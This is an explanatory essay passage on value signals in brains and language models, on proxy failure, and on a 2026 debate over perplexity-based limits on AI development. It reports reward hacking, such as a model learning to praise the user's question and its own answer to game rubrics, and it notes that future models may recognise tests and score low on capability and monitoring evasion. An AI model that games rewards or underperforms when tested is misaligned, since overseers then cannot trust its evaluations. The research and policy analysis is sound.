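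Hayden and Niv also suspect that some "value" cells encode the identity of particular options. Some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. With only three or four options in an experiment, a code for identity could easily produce the same pattern. They propose testing whether two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, produce the same activity as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. A match would rule out a code for familiar pictures, but cells that tracked the volume of liquid would also produce one. A stronger test would check whether one drop of grape juice produces the same activity as three drops of apple juice in an animal that values them equally.

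They would also like to see a signal that stays the same when preferences change for reasons other than a good's worth, such as extra attention. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes in such cases. Whether that is evidence against a value signal depends on how value is defined. Sripada holds that the core role of value is to select between options, and a signal with that role should change when preferences do.

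Their behavioural evidence is harder to dismiss. Palminteri and colleagues taught people which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When later asked to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, people tended to choose the punishing one. That makes sense if they had learned "pick this one" in each setting, but not if they had stored each option's average outcome. They may also have stored a score relative to what was normal in each setting, which would be a number but not a common currency for comparing options across settings.

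Sripada's defence sometimes places the currency a level higher, in the comparison of decision systems rather than options. Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system just recommends B. The two outputs have no common format, but the brain could still compare the value of relying on each system, given its accuracy, speed and effort. Experiments on when people plan and when they fall back on habit give this idea some support. This defence also makes the general theory harder to refute, since a number missing at one level may exist at another. Sripada accepts, though, that the theory could be false for particular kinds of decision.

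### Changing the signal

Recordings alone can't show that a signal causes a choice, so the two experiments reported in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* used electrical stimulation. A weak current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices accordingly, according to Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison without changing the offers' values. This is the best evidence so far that a brain contains something like the number, at least in monkeys choosing between juices.

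Evidence from brain damage is less clear. Camille and colleagues found that people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made circular choices between foods more often than healthy people did. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values, but any injury that made choices more random would also produce more circular choices. In rats, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex left choices unchanged, as switching off the outer part had done in earlier work. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, by Miller, Botvinick and Brody, fits Sripada's idea of a currency that works during learning.

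Rats and monkeys may represent value differently. In the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, separate groups of cells respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives, whereas monkey cells combine the two. The number may also have no single location in the brain. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value signals in three other regions and notes that interfering with any of them affects decisions.

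### One dopamine signal or several?

John and colleagues treat dopamine as the brain's proxy, and in the standard theory the dopamine signal is a single number. Dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, so if it expected two drops of juice and gets three, the signal is +1. In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) accepts this account of dopamine but argues that the brain as a whole balances many bodily needs and doesn't maximise a single utility.

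Newer recordings complicate the theory. Engelhard and colleagues (2019), in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, recorded more than 300 dopamine neurons in mice steering through a virtual maze. Different clusters of neurons responded to different things, including sights, movements and choices, but the clusters also responded to reward. The mice therefore seem to have had a shared reward signal with other signals added to it.

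Even the reward signal varies between neurons. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found that some neurons behave as if they expect large rewards and others as if they expect small ones. The same two drops of juice can therefore register as worse than expected in one cell and better than expected in its neighbour. Together the cells can represent the whole spread of likely rewards, not just the average. This takes several numbers, but they all concern amounts of the same reward, so the finding doesn't show that the brain keeps separate values for food and water.

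### Utilities in language models

With a language model whose weights are available, researchers can read and change every internal signal, which nobody can do with a monkey. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer A or B. The team repeated most questions ten times, swapped the order of the options, and fitted an average utility μ and a spread σ for each outcome:

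P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x leads y by 1, the model should pick x about 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, and about 76% of the time when both are 1.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, whereas coin tosses would give 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted answers left out of the fitting, and predicted them better for larger models. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These tests go beyond the original comparisons, so the numbers do more than summarise old answers. The models date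 from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how much the results depend on how the questions were asked. They questioned two versions of GPT-4o in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and in the middle of long programming logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. But a high correlation across many outcomes may mostly reflect easy cases, such as saving a child versus losing a little money, and close calls could still flip. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to questions about cultural values varied greatly with the question's format.

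The order of the options also matters. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues think the model expresses indifference by always picking the first option, and their utilities fit better when they average over both orders. But a slight bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, as would a gap in the model's ranking like Patricia's between her two careers. As with Patricia, a small improvement would test for exact indifference. If GPT-4o still picked whichever came first at $3,100, exact indifference couldn't explain the pattern.

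The team also trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to predict an outcome's utility from the activations its description produces. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models contain representations of utility, but the objection to the monkey recordings applies here too. Activations reflect whether a text mentions death, money or children, and a probe can combine these features into a score even if the model never does.

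If there is a stored utility, it needn't belong to the model as a whole. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. One network can evidently produce several different rankings, depending on the instructions it gets.

A direct test would be to push the activations along the probe's direction while the model reads about one outcome, say the parrot. If the probe has found a utility that the model uses, the model should then choose the parrot more often over every alternative, including kinds of outcome not used to train the probe, and the increases should match the formula's predictions. Mazeika and colleagues did change one small model's preferences, but by training it to give different answers to the A-or-B questions.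 That can change the model's choices whether or not it stores a utility.

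## Do several proxies fail less often than one?

People can game a number whether or not it exists inside the system that rewards them. If several proxies always amount to a single number, adding more might only produce a more complicated number to game.

### What counts as failure

John and colleagues expect pressure towards proxy failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. Suppose a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Explaining fractions well raises both scores and understanding. Drilling last year's questions raises scores but adds little understanding, and encouraging curiosity may do the reverse. Paying for scores gives teachers a reason to spend more time drilling, and they may take that time from the other two activities.

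This pressure doesn't always ruin the proxy. If every school inflates its grades by the same amount, the grades still show which pupils did better. The reply to commentators also separates "closed" failure, where using a proxy makes it a worse guide, from "open" failure, where it was a poor guide for some other reason. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help with open failure but tends to make closed failure worse.

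In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks the narrower question of when maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse by the standard of what we care about. A proxy can diverge from its goal and still leave us better off than we were at the start.

Several proxies can be redescribed as one number, but how hard that number is to game depends on how the proxies are combined. Suppose a university gives each researcher a single score based on one or more of five measures, and a researcher can fake 10 extra points on one of them. If the score is that measure alone, the researcher gains 10 points. If it is the average of all five, the gain is 2. If it is the lowest of the five, the researcher gains nothing unless the faked measure was the lowest.

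### The case for variety

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that a varied, changing set of proxies limits the harm. Their main example is the brain, where separate circuits drive feeding, drinking and mating. Each drive is a proxy for evolutionary fitness, and they think the drives track fitness better in balance than when one takes over, as in addiction. Similarly, they argue that someone with several partial views of a problem is less likely to get stuck on one approach.

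They also think the proxies need to be kept separate at times. In one experiment they cite, groups solved problems better when members worked alone for a while before combining their solutions. Genes are another example, because sexual reproduction keeps reshuffling them, so a gene has to work well in many combinations and not just with particular partners.

These examples make the proposal plausible, but most of them concern finding good solutions rather than resisting people who game a measure. Addiction also counts partly against the proposal, because drugs can take over a brain that already has many drives.

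Sacco, who thinks the brain balances many bodily needs, likewise wants economic models to include several criteria and a wider range of motives. Economists who treat purchases as evidence of rising utility will count sales of highly addictive products as a benefit, even when the products harm the people who buy them. John and colleagues welcome the idea but point out that Sacco gives little detail on how to deal with such products.

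John and colleagues accept that a variety of proxies can help, because one may make up for another's weaknesses. They also suggest changing the proxy from time to time. Hanoi could have paid for rat tails one month and for blocking sewer openings the next, so a rat farm might never have covered its costs. Another option is to give separate teams different proxies, although the teams may then need some isolation to keep the proxies from merging.

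### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that maximising an incomplete proxy drives everything the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level. Their model describes the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a minimum, and increasing any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources. The proxy rises with the features it includes and is unaffected by the rest.

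To prove this, suppose the proxy is at its maximum but some feature it ignores is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Neth illustrates this with two features, x and y, that can't fall below zero. True value is x + y, and the resource limit is:

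2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

If we start at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and maximise x alone, we end near (4.25, 0), which is worth only 4.25. The best possible state, about (3.32, 3.32), is worth 6.64.

What if the proxy also gives y some weight? The table extends Neth's example to several weights.

| Proxy | Where maximising it ends | True value |
|---|---|---|
| x | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| x + 0.1y | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
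| x + 0.25y | (4, 2) | 6.00 |
| x + 0.5y | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| x + y | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |

A weight of 0.25 is enough to prevent any loss relative to the starting point. With a weight of 0.5, the proxy gives y half its true weight and still achieves 97% of the best possible value. Every proxy in the table is a single number, so the improvement comes from including the missing feature, not from using more than one number.

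Using proxies for two features doesn't protect a third. Suppose true value is x + y + z, 2^x + 2^y + 2^z can be at most 28, and we start at (3, 3, 3), worth 9. Maximising x + y drives z to zero and ends near (3.75, 3.75, 0), worth about 7.5. Neth makes the same point more generally, that all the proxies in a set can miss something nobody knows how to measure.

### When leaving something out does harm

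The theorem doesn't show that maximising the proxy makes things worse overall. If we start at (2, 2), worth 4, maximising x still ends near (4.25, 0), but this is now a small improvement. The minimum on y limits the damage. If y could fall to −5, we would end near (4.32, −5), worth about −0.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns harm. They assume, roughly, that among feasible states, no feature can rise or fall without limit while true value stays above a given level. True value then eventually falls below any level we choose, provided that some ignored feature can go low enough. Neth objects that the minimum may not be that low in practice, as the start at (2, 2) shows. He also objects that the assumption rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail under such measures too.

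Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, under which maximising the proxy must eventually do harm. It holds when some feature the proxy ignores is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition because no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not. The condition requires only an ordinal ranking of states, which can leave some pairs incomparable.

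The result describes the end point of maximisation, so stopping early can help. From (3, 3), we can raise x to about 3.58 without lowering y, which brings true value to 6.58. Raising x further requires lowering y, which also lowers true value. Someone who maximised x alone but stopped at 3.58 would reach a higher true value than someone who maximised x + 0.5y to the end.

This assumes that the process doesn't lower y before it has to, and that someone notices when true value starts to fall. Neth thinks such a fall is often hard to notice, because the effects may be delayed or have other causes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change, so that it always includes the features whose changes matter most and least to true value at that moment. As Neth objects, this requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure in the first place.

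### Paying people for several tasks

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which the agent is an employee. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying more for one task can reduce effort on another. Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and finds an hour of test preparation just as tiring as an hour of creative work. Even a small bonus for test scores gives the teacher a reason to spend all 40 hours on test preparation.

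A bonus for creative work would help if the school could measure that work. The teacher will keep doing both tasks only if an extra hour on either brings the same reward. If the measure of creativity depends heavily on luck, a large bonus for it makes the teacher's income risky, so the school may prefer a small one. It then has to keep the bonus for test scores small too. If the school can't measure creative work at all, it may do best to pay a flat salary that doesn't depend on any proxy.

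This result depends on the teacher being willing to do some useful work without a bonus. It suggests that a regulator choosing between one proxy and several should also consider weakening the rewards. A second proxy helps only if it measures the neglected task reasonably well.

### Tests with learning agents

Some experiments directly compare several proxies with one. In 2023 Zack Dulberg and colleagues trained simulated agents to keep several bodily needs, such as food and water, near target levels. One kind of agent learned from a single combined reward. Another had a separate learning module for each need, which scored the available actions for that need, and the agent took the action with the highest total score.

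The agents with separate modules explored more without special encouragement and adapted better when the environment changed. A module whose need was unmet could push the agent towards places it would otherwise have ignored. But the modular agent still chose each action by a single total, so the experiment shows an advantage only in keeping rewards separate during learning. It doesn't test resistance to gaming, because both kinds of agent received rewards based on the needs they were supposed to meet.

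Reward models for language models allow a closer test. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton developed a method in which a large reward model represents the true goal and a smaller one, trained on labels from the large one, is the proxy. As a language model's score from the small reward model increases, its score from the large one first rises and then falls.

Thomas Coste and colleagues used this method in 2023 to test groups of five small reward models that differed only in the random choices made during training. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. When they used these scores to pick the best of many answers, the decline almost disappeared and performance improved by up to 70% over a single reward model. This held even when a quarter of the training judgements were wrong. When they used the scores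 to train the language model, the decline became smaller, and adding a mild penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

Both scoring rules produce one number. They work because when one reward model mistakenly scores an answer too high, the other four may not. They help less when the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose the true quality of answers and the errors in their scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, and we pick the top-scoring answer out of 100. Measured in units of that spread, the expected quality of the chosen answer is:

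| Scored by | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.77 |
| Average of five models with unrelated errors | 2.29 |
| Average of five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 | 1.85 |
| True quality | 2.51 |

Combining five models helps little if they share most of their errors. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of reward models. The groups reduced gaming more when each model had its own initial training on text than when the models shared that training and differed only in later steps. Even the better groups didn't eliminate gaming, because all their members made some of the same mistakes. In one task, for example, the reward models all overrated lists, so language models learned to format their answers that way.

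### Rewards that measure different things

The reward models in such a group are all meant to measure the same thing. In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues instead combined rewards for different qualities. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its replies matched the wording of reference replies, and the other measured whether the replies had the right intent, such as asking a question.

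Each reward was a useful guide only up to a point, and that point shifted when the researchers used both rewards together, because the two were correlated. To address this, they set a target for each reward and adjusted its weight during training. As a reward approached its target, its weight fell, so training did less to increase it further. This led to better results on a separate evaluation score than fixed weights did. But the researchers needed that score to find the targets, and the score itself combined automatic measures.

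More recent training methods use rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should do. A rubric for a medical question might include mentioning a dangerous symptom and recommending a visit to a doctor. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to check answers against rubrics written for each question, then trained a small model on the results. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, this model scored roughly 30% higher than one trained on a single overall rating. This is good evidence that rubrics can improve training, but weaker evidence that they prevent gaming, because HealthBench also uses rubrics to score answers.

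Zenan Huang and colleagues saw gaming in 2025, in a system with more than 10,000 rubrics. Their model learned to begin answers by praising the user's question and to end them by describing how good the answer was. The existing rubrics did not prevent this. The researchers closed the gap by adding one that penalised the behaviour, but they could do so only after they had noticed it.

How the rewards are combined matters too. A common training method compares answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average total reward from each answer's total and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer in a pair earns one reward and the other earns none, the totals are 1 and 0. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns none, the totals are 2 and 0. Both pairs become +1 and −1 after the adjustment, so the answer that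 earned both rewards scores no higher than the answer that earned one.

In 2026, Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues proposed adjusting each reward separately before adding them together. The first pair then gets +1 and −1, and the second gets +2 and −2. Liu and colleagues report better results than with the usual method on tool use, mathematics and programming. The method helps a model learn from all its rewards, but it can't supply a reward that nobody thought to include.

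### A speed limit for AI

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began debating whether one number could serve as a limit on AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. Its logarithm, also called loss, is:

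log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A token is a word or part of a word. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The proposal had some urgency because perplexity was falling faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year.

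In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

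OpenAI's older models show how much a limit on loss can miss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). In another of Kaplan's comparisons, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Reporting loss on a different scale can't fix this, because loss and capability scores put the two models in opposite orders.

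In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, rewarding one feature moves resources away from the features the reward omits. A regulator's limit on one feature can have the opposite effect, because developers who still want more capable models have a reason to put more resources into the features it leaves unrestricted. Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

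Kaplan's other objection is that a company could, with almost no effort, make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would assign zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

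Comparisons can also go wrong when nobody is cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. The log-perplexity is 1.39 for a model that treats the word as one token, but averages 0.69 per token for a model that splits it into two. Measuring loss per word or per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared set of test texts.

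Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity. They think even an incomplete limit would slow progress, and that developers could improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They would therefore also restrict work on those methods.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add others. According to 凤凰网科技, the additions are a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Developers could agree to stop when any measure reached its limit. They could still write that rule as one number by converting loss to a scale on which higher means more capable, dividing each measure by its limit, and taking the highest result. A limit of 145 on the capability score would have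 triggered a stop at o3, even though its loss didn't stand out.

A company that disguised its model's loss would then have to hide the model's progress on the other measures too. But some of those measures could fail together. Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that behaved differently when tested could get scores that are too low for both its capability and its ability to evade monitoring, much as one kind of answer can get too high a score from five similar reward models at once.
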